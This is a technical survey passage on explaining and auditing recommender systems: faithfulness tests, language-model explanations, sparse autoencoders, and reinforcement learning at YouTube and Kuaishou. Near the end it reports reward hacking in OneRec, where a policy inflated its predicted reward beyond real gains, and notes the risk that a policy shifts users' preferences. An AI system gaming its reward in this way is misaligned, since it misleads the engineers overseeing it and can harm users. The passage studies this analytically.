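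Even well-designed tests can disagree. Suppose the user has also watched an oven review, and the model gives the pizza recipe 0.80 with all three videos in the history. Removing the pasta video lowers the score only to 0.75, because the bread video makes up for most of the loss. Removing the oven review lowers it to 0.55, so a deletion test ranks the oven review as the better explanation. But the recipe scores only 0.12 with the oven review alone and 0.50 with the pasta video alone, so an insertion test ranks the pasta video higher. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that measures of these two kinds can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It argues that the choice of test must be justified by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. Someone who wants fewer pizza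 recipes needs to know what to delete, so a deletion test suits them better.

A more basic objection to both kinds of test is that removing part of a history can give the model an input unlike any it saw in training. If a model has learned from histories of a hundred events, its score for a history containing only the pasta video may depend more on how it treats new users than on the video. Researchers could retrain the model without the removed items, but that takes a lot of computation. When calculating attributions, Barkan and colleagues address a similar problem by starting from other users' real histories instead of a blank one.

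Pandey and colleagues trained a second copy of each recommender with 5 per cent of events hidden at random, then used this copy for the deletion tests. Because it was trained on incomplete histories, a gap alone should not distort its predictions. But the copy may rely on different events from the original, which is the model being explained. Random hiding is also unlikely to remove all of a user's football clips at once, as a deletion test might. The published scores are averages over many users, so a score of −0.9 doesn't guarantee that any particular user's explanation is right.

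### Explanations written by language models

A list of attributions is not pleasant to read, so developers increasingly use language models to write explanations. Some train a text generator on customer reviews to produce, for a given user and product, something like the review that the user wrote. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object in *FIRE* that this confuses the user's opinion with the system's reasoning. Other developers give a general-purpose language model the name of the recommended item, perhaps with the user's history or some output from the recommender, and ask for a short explanation.

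In either approach, the text can be fluent but unrelated to the ranking. For example, the generator can use information about films and reviews to write a convincing paragraph about why someone might enjoy a film, without any information about why the recommender chose it.

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, varied how much information a language model was given to explain a recommendation. They took 989 film recommendations from a system that finds paths through a knowledge graph, a network of films, actors, genres and other entities. The language model then wrote explanations under 18 different sets of instructions. Six of these included neither the user's history nor any information about the recommender, yet three of the six still asked for an explanation that would make the system more transparent. The team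 compared ratings of the explanations from 14 other language models with ratings from 216 people. The models and the people agreed moderately on which explanations were better, but neither group reliably detected content that wasn't factual. A platform that chooses explanations by user ratings could therefore select ones with invented content.

Kabongo and Guigue checked the individual statements in generated explanations in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025). They used a language model to break Amazon reviews into short claims, such as that a sweater has a cute design or that its material feels cheap, and built a reference explanation from each review. They then tested six explanation generators on five product categories. The generated texts scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, which usually runs from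 0 to 1. But according to a second language model, the reference explanations supported only 4 to 33 per cent of the generated statements.

Some of the unsupported statements may have been true of the product, since a reviewer doesn't mention everything. A higher score would not have shown faithfulness. The test reviews were not part of the training data, so they can't have caused the recommendations, and a generator that predicted every opinion in them could still be wrong about what caused the ranking. A later study, *Rank, Don't Generate* (Guigue, 2026), had systems choose statements from existing reviews, which prevents them from inventing text. When they chose among statements about the recommended product, picking popular ones worked better on average than leading personalised models.

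*X-KGRank* (2026) includes an example in which even the accurate text does not give the reason for the recommendation. Its recommender connected a fan of classic films to *Batman Forever* and *Lifeboat* through patterns in people's ratings. The text generated by the language model Mistral-7B correctly praised Val Kilmer's performance as Batman and summarised the plot of *Lifeboat*, but it did not mention those rating patterns. The details in the text from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were made up, yet that text scored higher than Mistral's on an automatic quality measure.

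Developers can give the language model the results of an attribution or counterfactual method and ask it only to put them into words, but they still need to test the finished text. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) describes one check, which swaps a place in someone's history for a place another person visited and then regenerates the explanation. If the text changes, the generator is using the history, but the ranking may not depend on the same place. To test whether it does, developers need to delete the places the text names and run the recommender again.

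### Patterns that one explanation cannot reveal

All these methods produce *local* explanations, each for one recommendation to one user. Afchar and colleagues point out that finding systematic bias requires a *global* view of many decisions, which researchers can sometimes build by combining local explanations. Pandey and colleagues did this by averaging attributions over many histories. They found that recent events counted most for films but not for short videos, and that popular items did not receive consistently higher attributions.

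Averages like these show which inputs matter in general, but they can still hide unequal treatment. Suppose a site recommends an engineering job to 80,000 of a million men and to 50,000 of a million women with similar reading histories. Every recipient sees "because you read about bridge design", and every explanation passes a deletion test. Only someone who knows the users' gender and compares the two groups can see the difference. The women who would have seen the job if the site had treated them like the men get no explanation, because the site explains only the jobs it recommends.

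## Finding readable features inside the model

An explanation of a single recommendation links what the user did to what the system showed, but leaves out what the model computed in between. In the engineering-job example, the model may have represented each reader's gender in its internal numbers, and engineers who could read those numbers could look for it directly. Researchers have been trying to make this possible with sparse autoencoders, a tool borrowed from language model research.

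### More concepts than numbers

One position in an embedding seldom has one meaning, partly because rotating all the embeddings leaves the recommendations unchanged. A model can also represent more concepts than its embeddings have positions, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose a model fits four concepts into two numbers by giving each concept a direction:

- cooking: (0.8, 0.6)
- football: (−0.6, 0.8)
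- comedy: (−0.8, −0.6)
- music: (0.6, −0.8)

Suppose a video about match-day snacks scores 0.7 for cooking and 0.2 for football. If the cooking direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the football direction is (−0.6, 0.8), the video's embedding is 0.7 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.44, 0.58). We can tell little about the video's topic from the first number alone, since cooking and music both raise it.

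Superposition works well only if few concepts occur together. Comedy points in the opposite direction from cooking, so a funny cooking video with 0.5 of each gets the embedding (0, 0), the same as a video with none of the four concepts. This problem is milder in an embedding of several hundred numbers, which has room for a great many directions that barely overlap.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon argue in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) that user embeddings have this form. If a shopper's embedding is the average of the embeddings of their purchases, and those purchases come from a few habits, then the shopper's embedding is roughly a weighted sum of one direction per habit. Coffee connoisseurs and home baristas buy similar things, so their directions overlap even when the embedding has enough positions to give each habit its own. The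 argument holds only approximately for transformers.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to copy embeddings through a wide layer of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, give a standard version. For an embedding x, it has four parts:

1. *Encoder:* z = W_encᵀ(x − b). The network subtracts a learned offset b, then each unit takes the dot product of the result with its own list of weights.
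2. *Top-K activation:* a = TopK(ReLU(z)). ReLU turns negative values into zero, and TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero.
3. *Decoder:* x̂ = W_dec a + b. Each unit has a direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the unit's activation, adds up the results and restores the offset.
4. *Loss:* ‖x − x̂‖² + γL_aux. The first term is the squared difference between the embedding and its copy. The second discourages units that never become active.

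Take the match-day video, (0.44, 0.58), and four units whose encoder weights and decoder directions both match the four concepts. The offset is zero and K is 1.

| Unit | Encoder | After ReLU | After top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.8 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Football | −0.6 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Comedy | −0.8 × 0.44 − 0.6 × 0.58 = −0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Music | 0.6 × 0.44 − 0.8 × 0.58 = −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

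The decoder returns 0.70 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.56, 0.42), and the squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. When K is 2, the football unit also stays active and the decoder reproduces the embedding exactly. A smaller K gives people less to read but loses more of the embedding.

The autoencoder learns the directions during training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss over many embeddings. Because only a few units can be active at a time, the copies are better when each unit captures something that many embeddings share. The loss doesn't reward meanings that people would recognise, so someone has to label the units afterwards. Ahmadov and Mansoury's autoencoder had 4,096 units, and they tried keeping 16, 32 or 48 of them active. Other researchers replace top-K with a penalty on total activation.

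Once a unit has a label, an engineer can *steer* the recommender by changing the unit's activation and passing the decoded embedding to the rest of the model. Raising the football unit's activation from 0.2 to 0.7 changes the match-day video's embedding to (0.14, 0.98). The embedding's dot product with a football fan's embedding of (−0.6, 0.8) rises from 0.20 to 0.70.

### Turning a genre up or down

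Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied the method to two small transformers, GPTRec and BERT4Rec. They used film histories from MovieLens and, for GPTRec, also listening histories from Music4All. The transformers represented each step of a history with 64 numbers, and the main autoencoder had 2,048 units. To label the units, the team picked the one whose activations correlated best with each of the films' listed genres.

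For GPTRec on films, the correlation between a genre and its best-matching autoencoder unit averaged 0.44 over 19 genres. It was 0.71 for horror but only 0.29 for crime. The best match among the transformer's own 64 numbers averaged 0.20. The comparison favours the autoencoder because the best of its 2,048 units is likely to beat the best of 64 numbers, even if neither set is especially readable. Some units matched categories outside the genre list, such as Japanese anime, the *Star Wars* series and non-English films.

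The team then changed the value of the science-fiction unit. One user's list contained mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the unit to 2 brought in several science-fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them, though many were also action films or thrillers. Another user's list was all science fiction. Setting the unit to 0 removed only some of these films, so other units must also have represented this user's taste for the genre. Setting it to −2 removed them all.

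Activations are never negative in normal use and seldom reach 5, so the extreme settings show what the unit's direction can do but are weak evidence of how much the unit usually contributes. Still, across the test users, the share of each of five genres rose steadily as the team raised the matching unit's activation.

Even without steering, replacing the transformer's numbers with the autoencoder's copy of them reduced accuracy somewhat. The accuracy measure, NDCG, is higher when the film a user chose next is nearer the top of the list.

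| Active units on average | NDCG for the top ten |
|---|---|
| Original model, no autoencoder | 0.100 |
| 102 | 0.098 |
| 29 | 0.095 |
| 9 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.058 |

The team chose the version with 102 active units. That leaves more active values to interpret than the 64 numbers they replaced, although more of them have a recognisable meaning. Steering also lowered NDCG, mostly by less than 10 per cent for settings between −2 and 2, but settings beyond 5 could lower it sharply.

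An ordinary classifier, trained to recognise each genre from the transformer's numbers, produced directions that steered the model about as well as the sparse autoencoder's. Someone who already knows which concept to look for may not need a sparse autoencoder, but a sparse autoencoder can find concepts, such as anime, that nobody had listed.

### Finding the units that favour popular items

Ahmadov and Mansoury looked for the units that make a recommender favour popular items. They used the SASRec transformer with data on films from MovieLens and music from Last.fm. For each real user they made two artificial histories of the same length, one containing only popular items and the other only unpopular ones.

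They labelled each unit by its *Cohen's d*, the difference between its average activations for popular and unpopular histories divided by their typical spread. If a unit averages 0.6 for the popular histories and 0.2 for the unpopular ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both, d is 2. Their method, PopSteer, lowers the activations of units with a positive d and raises those of units with a negative d, making larger changes to units more strongly linked to popularity.

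The Gini index in the table measures how unevenly the system spreads its recommendations across items. It is 0 when every item appears equally often and close to 1 when a few items make up nearly all the recommendations.

| Units changed | MovieLens: Gini | MovieLens: NDCG | Last.fm: Gini | Last.fm: NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.749 | 0.117 | 0.586 | 0.625 |
| The 1,024 with the strongest links | 0.747 | 0.117 | 0.519 | 0.619 |
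| All 4,096 | 0.668 | 0.111 | 0.483 | 0.604 |
| All 4,096, with random noise | 0.739 | 0.111 | 0.588 | 0.602 |

Changing all the units made the recommendations more evenly spread and reduced accuracy by about 5 per cent on MovieLens and 3 per cent on Last.fm. Random noise reduced accuracy by about as much but barely affected the spread, so the more even spread depended on which units were raised and which were lowered.

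The table gives less reason to expect a short list of "popularity units". On Last.fm, the 1,024 units with the strongest links produced most of the improvement. On MovieLens, the top 1,024 produced almost none, which suggests that the preference for popular films was spread over thousands of units.

### Clear labels that do not give control

*From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) tested two recommenders that compress the list of items a user liked into an embedding, then expand it into a score for every item. ELSA does this with simple matrix multiplication and MultVAE with a deeper neural network. The data came from about 160,000 MovieLens users and 570,000 listeners in the Million Song Dataset.

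For films, the team labelled units with tags written by MovieLens users, looking for tags and units that matched each other distinctively. "Quentin Tarantino" and "James Bond" activated a narrow set of units, while "boring" activated a wide one. One unit was the best match for "FBI", "Anthony Hopkins", "Edward Norton" and "Ralph Fiennes", which are all connected to films about Hannibal Lecter. Someone who saw only the "FBI" tag could easily have misread the unit.

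To steer recommendations, the team mixed the user's activations with the chosen unit. At a strength of 0.15, the mix was 85 per cent the user's own profile and 15 per cent the unit. For one user who liked classic Hollywood films and musicals, boosting the "love story" unit brought up *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*.

Mild steering worked for ELSA users in general. In MultVAE, boosting the unit that best represented each tag failed completely, because many tags led to the same units. Choosing the unit most unique to each tag helped, but steering still worked less well than in ELSA. Yet by one measure, tags and units matched more selectively in MultVAE than in ELSA. A unit can therefore have a clear label and still be useless for changing recommendations.

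The loss of accuracy also depended on the recommender. With 32 active units, ELSA kept 94 per cent of its original NDCG on films. Training the autoencoder to preserve the direction of each embedding, instead of its exact position, raised that to 97 per cent, but the same change made MultVAE's recommendations much worse.

Steering had a much smaller effect in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026). The recommender was a matrix factorization model with 20 numbers per embedding, trained on purchases from Amazon Fashion. The autoencoder had 50 units, trained so that the first five alone produced a rough copy of the input and later ones added detail. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled each unit from the names and categories of the 25 products that activated it most strongly.

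Six units got labels related to women's fashion. The researchers scaled these units for 50 users and measured the share of women's products across the users' top 50 products. Multiplying the units by 1.5 raised the share from 53 to 54 per cent, and multiplying them by 0.5 lowered it to 52 per cent. This is weak evidence that the labels identify what the units do, because each change is only 25 products out of 2,500 and the researchers did not report the effect of scaling six random units.

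The labels also conflicted with a numerical check, in which one of the six units had one of the lowest scores of all 50 for how similar its products' embeddings were. The loss in accuracy is unknown because the paper compares two kinds of autoencoder with each other and gives no figure for the original recommender.

### Is the list of features complete?

Even if an auditor checks every unit and finds none that responds to gender, the recommender may still use gender, because the autoencoder may have failed to capture it or split it among units with other labels. Neither matching labels nor steering labeled units can rule this out.

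A low copying error doesn't rule it out either. In the match-day example with K at 1, the squared error was only 0.04, but the copy lost the football part completely, and the football fan's score for the video fell from 0.20 to 0. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained only to copy embeddings reproduced the original rankings poorly. They added a second term to the loss, the squared difference between the recommender's original score for a user-item pair and its score using the copies. This made the rankings more faithful, but giving the term too much weight made the units less readable.

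Their results also show how much a list of features can depend on the model. On MovieLens, they found a general action-film unit in a matrix factorization model. In a neural network trained on the same data, they found one only for action films of the 1990s.

Checking completeness properly requires a model whose true features are known. Kozaczuk and colleagues made one by defining 75 shopping habits and having a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 imaginary shoppers, each with two to six habits. They trained SASRec on these histories, then trained a 300-unit autoencoder on the resulting user embeddings. The autoencoder recovered directions that closely matched 73 of the 75 habits.

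It did less well at measuring how much each habit mattered to a given shopper. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its estimates scored 0.58, while the best possible linear method, which was given the right answers, scored 0.78. The shoppers' purchases also followed the pattern the theory assumes. Real shoppers' purchases may not, and nobody has a list of their true habits to check the estimates against.

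Training the units' directions may also matter less than it seems to. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite a 2026 study of language models by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders whose decoder directions stayed random could match fully trained ones. Kozaczuk and colleagues tested a similar autoencoder on artificial data, letting its directions move only a little from their random starting points. It kept up with fully trained ones when units greatly outnumbered the embedding's positions but fell behind otherwise. Klenitskiy and colleagues had 32 units for every position, so a comparison with random directions would have been useful. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good performance doesn't guarantee that the same features will turn up again, so repeating the training is another check.

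### From small models to production

All these readable features come from models far smaller than the largest in live use. GPTRec's three layers have roughly 150,000 parameters, assuming the usual proportions, while ByteDance's live ranking models have 7 billion outside their embedding tables. A larger model may have many more features to label.

Sparse autoencoders can run at production scale, at least for retrieval. *The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test at Recombee, which supplies recommenders to other businesses. The catalogue had on the order of 100 million items. The autoencoder turned text embeddings of 768 numbers into 4,096 units with 32 active, cutting storage per 100 million items from 307 gigabytes to 26. About 8.5 million users saw each version, and the click rate was 1.35 per cent lower with the sparse embeddings than with the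 full ones. Recombee's aim was to save memory, and the test didn't examine whether anyone could read the units. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) cites this test as evidence that sparse embeddings are feasible in real systems.

In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, company researchers Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026) used public data to train ELSA with sparse embeddings from the outset, gradually reducing how many numbers each item could use. On a collection of 10,000 books, the ordinary model had an NDCG of 0.489. The sparse version scored 0.477 with 16 active numbers per book, while an autoencoder of the same size added after training scored 0.413. The recommender uses the sparse numbers directly, so there is no need to check whether they are an accurate copy of its embeddings. The researchers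 found groups such as detective fiction and children's classics, but they judged readability only by inspecting examples.

The Amazon team labelled units using the purchase histories of about 5,000 US shoppers, then used these readable features to search for new parents and people who had recently moved house. The shoppers they selected included 5.3 times as many such people as a random selection would have. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out a privacy risk, because anyone with the embeddings and a few example histories could search for sensitive traits in the same way. A company could use the labels to find and remove a sensitive feature, but only if the autoencoder had separated it from other features.

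## What reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty

Most of the models examined so far predict events that can be observed soon afterwards, such as a reply, a purchase or the next film watched. An engineer can check these predictions against the log. If a model gives each of a thousand posts a 2 per cent chance of a reply, about twenty should get one. Reinforcement learning can train a recommender on what happens over a longer period, so a video's score may depend on a forecast of what the user will watch an hour later. An engineer could label every unit inside the model and still not know whether that forecast was right.

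### From predicting a click to choosing a sequence

The *state* is what the system has recorded about the user at a given moment, usually a summary of their history. An *action* is a recommendation. The *reward* is a number that follows the action, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a click one step later is worth 0.9 and a click ten steps later about 0.35. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the discounted sum of all the rewards.

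Suppose the system can show one of two items, and only two steps matter.

| Item | Average clicks now | Average clicks later | Value with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, a clip of match highlights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 |
| Y, the first lesson of a cooking course | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.11 |

A recommender that ranks by the chance of a click shows X, but a policy trained to maximise the return shows Y because people who start the course tend to come back for the next lesson. Y ranks above X only when the discount is above 0.5, so an engineer could reverse the order by changing one setting, as with X's reply weight.

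No single log entry contains the reason for showing Y. One entry records that the user saw the first lesson and perhaps ignored it, and a later one may record a click on the second lesson. The 0.9 is an average over what many similar users did afterwards, and it holds only if the system later offers the second lesson. If a change to retrieval stops that lesson from becoming a candidate, the 0.9 is wrong, even though neither the user nor the first lesson has changed.

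Crediting an early recommendation for what happens later also weakens the tests used on single explanations. Suppose an engineer deletes a bread video from the history and Y's value falls from 1.11 to 0.93. This deletion test gives the same result whether the chance of clicking now dropped by 0.18 or the expected later clicks dropped by 0.2, which the discount reduces to 0.18.

### Learning from an older policy's logs

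*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an early large system of this kind at YouTube. The team trained a policy to pick candidates from millions of videos, and a separate model then ranked them alongside candidates from other sources. Unclicked videos received no reward, and the team added up the rewards for clicked videos over four to ten hours.

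REINFORCE, the algorithm YouTube used, raises the probability of each recommended video in proportion to the return that followed. This works well if the policy being trained also made the recommendations. But older versions of the policy and other recommenders had made them, and the videos those systems showed frequently had more chances to earn rewards.

The team demonstrated the problem with ten imaginary items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new policy learns to show each item in proportion to the item's reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It then shows the best item 4.5 per cent of the time, the same as the worst, and the two middle items 13.6 per cent each.

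The remedy is to multiply each update by a *correction ratio*, the new policy's probability of recommending the video divided by the old policy's. If the new policy recommends a video with probability 0.02 and the old one recommended it with probability 0.005, the update is multiplied by four. With this correction, the simulated learner settled on the best item.

YouTube could not record the old probabilities, because several recommenders had produced the logs and some of them always made the same choice in the same state. The team trained a second output of the network to estimate the probabilities. A full correction would also multiply the ratios for all later steps, but the product can grow quickly (ten ratios of 2 give 1,024), so the team used only the ratio for the current step and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52 per cent. To explain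 why this policy favours a video, an engineer therefore needs to know what followed past recommendations of it, how often other recommenders would have shown it, and what the cap was.

YouTube shows several videos at once, which calls for another adjustment. If the system draws K videos and each draw picks a given video with probability p, the video appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The slope of this formula, K(1 − p)^(K−1), becomes an extra multiplier on the update. For K = 16:

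- p = 0.01 gives 16 × 0.99^15, or about 13.8.
- p = 0.1 gives 16 × 0.9^15, or about 3.3.
- p = 0.3 gives 16 × 0.7^15, or about 0.08.

Training quickly raises the probability of a promising but rarely chosen video, then almost stops raising it once the video is nearly certain to appear. In a simulation with two places to fill, one item was worth 10 points, another 9 and the rest 1 each. The ordinary correction put almost all the probability on the best item, while the top-K version split it between the best two, at roughly 60 to 40 according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Because the same rewards produced very different probabilities under the two corrections, a policy's probabilities don't measure each item's expected reward.

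The live tests gave these results:

| Change | Watch time | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Adding data from deliberate exploration | +0.07% | none reported |
| Correction ratio | no significant change | 0.53% more videos viewed |
| Top-K multiplier, K = 16 | +0.85% | 0.16% fewer videos viewed |

The correction ratio also nearly tripled the share of candidates that the old model did not favour. According to the survey, each improved system became the baseline for the next test, so the gains can't be added together.

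### The value of a whole page

The top-K multiplier helps to fill a page but doesn't estimate what the page is worth. Learning a separate value for every possible page soon becomes impractical, because even 20 items make 1,140 different pages of three. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, introduced a method called SlateQ that needs only a value for each item. It assumes that the user picks at most one item from a page, and that the reward and the user's next state depend only on that pick. Then:

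value of page = sum over items (probability that the user picks the item × long-term value if picked)

Suppose a page has two places, and the probability that a user picks an option is proportional to its appeal. A pizza recipe has an appeal of 3, a cooking course 1 and leaving without a pick 1. The recipe leads to 10 minutes of viewing in the long run and the course to 40, so the page's expected viewing time is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 14 minutes. If a celebrity clip that has an appeal of 8 and also leads to 10 minutes replaces the recipe, the expected time falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 12 minutes, because the clip draws people away from the course. An explanation of why the recommender left out the clip would have to mention the course.

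To save time, the version that Ie and colleagues tested on YouTube's home page scored each item separately, multiplying its appeal by its long-term value. In the example, the clip scores 80, the course 40 and the recipe 30, so this method picks the clip and the course even though another page is worth more. An engineer who assumed that the system always maximises the page's value would explain this choice wrongly.

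The test ran for three weeks, and users of the new system spent significantly more time on what they watched than users of the existing system did. The two systems had the same inputs and network structure, but the new one learned to predict long-term engagement instead of immediate engagement. For each clicked video, the training target was the engagement recorded at the time plus the next page's value, as estimated by an earlier copy of the same network. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a recommender harder to check without making it larger, because part of the target comes from the model instead of the log.

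### What Kuaishou rewards

Newer systems often use a second model to supply the reward. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou describes such a system in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). OneRec replaces the separate retrieval and ranking stages with a single model that generates a three-part code for each video it recommends. By the time of the report, it handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps.

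After ordinary training on past behaviour, OneRec goes through reinforcement learning on 1 per cent of users:

1. The current policy generates 512 videos for a user.
2. A reward model scores each video.
3. The system subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes videos with positive results more likely and videos with negative results less likely.

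When scores are normalized within each group, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The best video in the low-scoring group is therefore reinforced as strongly as the best in the high-scoring group.

The main reward, called the P-Score, comes from a neural network. Separate parts learn to predict clicks, likes, long views and other responses, and a final part combines what they have learned with information about the user and the video. X uses a weighted sum instead, which anyone can recalculate. Kuaishou's engineers argue that such weights are hard to tune by hand and ignore differences between users. But with a network in place of the sum, anyone investigating a recommendation has to explain two opaque models, the policy and the network that computes its main reward.

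The company also rewards the model for producing valid codes, meaning codes that correspond to real videos. With 8,192 possible values for each part, there are about 550 billion codes, far more than there are videos. Reinforcement learning had pushed the share of valid codes below half. When the team rewarded validity only among the five most probable codes out of 128, those five soon became fully valid while the rest did not. When the team changed only the selection, choosing the five at random, the overall share of valid codes rose to 95 per cent.

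Other parts of the reward are easier to interpret than anything in the policy. OneRec tended to show more videos from content farms, which repost and recut other people's material. Kuaishou set a target share for these videos and multiplied their reward by a number below 1 whenever their share exceeded the target. Their exposure fell by 9.59 per cent, while viewing time remained stable. An outsider who could see this rule would know that the company was trying to suppress these videos, but not which videos would replace them.

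Reinforcement learning with the P-Score increased time spent in the main app by 0.26 per cent and in a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite, by 0.22 per cent. When the reward model also chose among the generated videos before users saw them, the whole system increased time spent in the two apps by 0.54 and 1.24 per cent over the old pipeline. Without that selection, the gains were 0.01 and 0.06 per cent, below the 0.1 per cent that Kuaishou treats as significant.

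It is doubtful that OneRec plans ahead at all. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, argue that it learns to agree with its ranking model and does not optimise long-term reward. If they are right, the delayed-credit problem in the cooking example applies less to OneRec, and the main thing to explain is the reward model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OneMall*, describe a similar arrangement in Kuaishou's shopping service, which has over 400 million daily users. There, the ranking model supplies rewards for retrieval. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), OneRec has also used a reward model to produce pairs of better and worse outputs, and the recommender learns directly from these pairs.

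Training can be unstable too. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, found that in widely used methods a few negative examples can dominate training. An engineer investigating a change in a recommender trained this way may have to find a handful of dislikes among millions of examples. The researchers tested a penalty on disliked videos that shrinks as a video's probability approaches zero. For a logged video with a probability of 0.001 and a correction ratio of 1, the new penalty is about a thousand times weaker than the usual one. On public data, training became more stable and accuracy remained competitive.

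### Rewards that stand in for satisfaction

None of these systems can measure satisfaction directly, so they reward something that tends to accompany it, which makes their results hard to interpret. In one YouTube test, the correction ratio led people to view more videos without spending more time, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of greater enjoyment. In another, the top-K multiplier led people to spend more time on slightly fewer videos, and the researchers counted that as an improvement too. Either interpretation may be right, but neither test asked users what they thought.

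Kuaishou saw a larger conflict when it used a single prediction, the chance that a user will view a video, as the reward. With 32 videos generated per request, OneRec without reinforcement learning had 1.62 per cent more watch time than the old pipeline and 4.18 per cent fewer video views. With reinforcement learning, those differences grew to 3.17 per cent more watch time and 9.87 per cent fewer views. *OneRec Technical Report* says that longer viewing doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations. When the P-Score was the reward, reinforcement learning raised both measures.

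A policy can also raise its predicted reward without a matching change in what people do, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In one test, generating the training videos with the current policy instead of an earlier version raised the predicted reward by 5.6 per cent. The gain in time spent in the app rose only from 1.51 to 1.56 per cent, so an engineer watching only the predicted reward would have overestimated the improvement. The report attributes the gap to slight reward hacking caused by a poorly defined reward.

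*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that tries to avoid this by using recorded behaviour as the reward. The system compares how long someone watched a video with how long they watched earlier videos of similar length. If someone watches for 40 seconds, and eight of their ten earlier plays lasted 40 seconds or less, the video scores 0.8. The top quarter of scores in each training batch count as +1, an explicit dislike counts as −1, and everything else counts as 0. The table gives the main app's results from live tests that compared this reward with the reward model and with a combination of the two.

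| Reward | Time in app | Likes | Follows | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.27% | +6.6% | +7.3% | +15.5% |
| Recorded behaviour | +0.30% | +2.4% | +2.0% | +0.9% |
| Both | +0.28% | +7.0% | +8.5% | +8.8% |

All three versions increased time in the app by about the same amount but had very different effects on how people interacted. A company that judged them only by that measure would think them interchangeable.

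Rewards based on user feedback remove the gap between predicted and recorded viewing, but they don't rule out reward hacking, contrary to what the report says. People can watch for a long time and regret it afterwards, and a policy that optimises over time might raise its return by changing what users want.

The source of the training data also made a large difference. With only logs from the old pipeline, the new reward lowered comments in the main app by 5.0 per cent compared with the first version of OneRec. With logs from OneRec's own recommendations included, it raised them by 6.4 per cent. Kuaishou could not recover the old pipeline's probabilities, so it set the correction ratio for those logs to 1. An engineer could not have predicted from the reward formula alone whether comments would rise or fall.

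### Exploration and rarely logged actions

A recommender that shows only what already looks best gets no feedback on the alternatives. YouTube therefore filled some places with the most probable videos and drew the rest at random from other likely candidates, giving more probable videos a better chance. The full explanation for why a video appeared can therefore include a random draw with, for example, a one-in-fifty chance. Two people with identical histories can get different pages, and so can one person who refreshes. An investigator who deletes a like and sees a video disappear needs to repeat the comparison many times to rule out chance.

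Exploration also makes a later policy easier to evaluate, because the log contains a wider range of recommendations. Chen and colleagues ruled out choosing videos completely at random because this would probably produce inappropriate recommendations, so the log still contains little data on videos that no policy was likely to recommend.

Suppose the old policy showed a video once in 100,000 recommendations and a new policy would show it one time in ten. A log of a million recommendations contains only about ten examples of that video, each with a correction ratio of 10,000. If the evaluator uses the full ratio, those ten examples can determine the result. Capping the ratio at 10 reduces their influence by a factor of 1,000, but the estimate then largely leaves out what the new policy does differently.

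Matveev and colleagues at the Russian company VK show how badly the available methods can disagree. They trained a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions. A like earned 1 point and listening to a whole track earned 0.1, with a discount of 0.9. The recommendations in the log had an average return of 0.59 per session. The team then estimated what their new policy would have earned:

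| Method | How it works | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Reweights the logged rewards by correction ratios | 1.47 |
| Direct method | Plays out sessions with a learned model of listeners | 0.54 |
| Doubly robust | Combines the two | 0.63 |

By one method, the new policy is two and a half times as good as the old one. By another it is slightly worse, and by a third slightly better. The team considers the first figure the least reliable, because of capping and errors in the old policy's estimated probabilities. The new policy scored higher than two ordinary recommenders trained on the same data by all three methods, but by the direct method it beat the better one by only 0.5395 to 0.5384.

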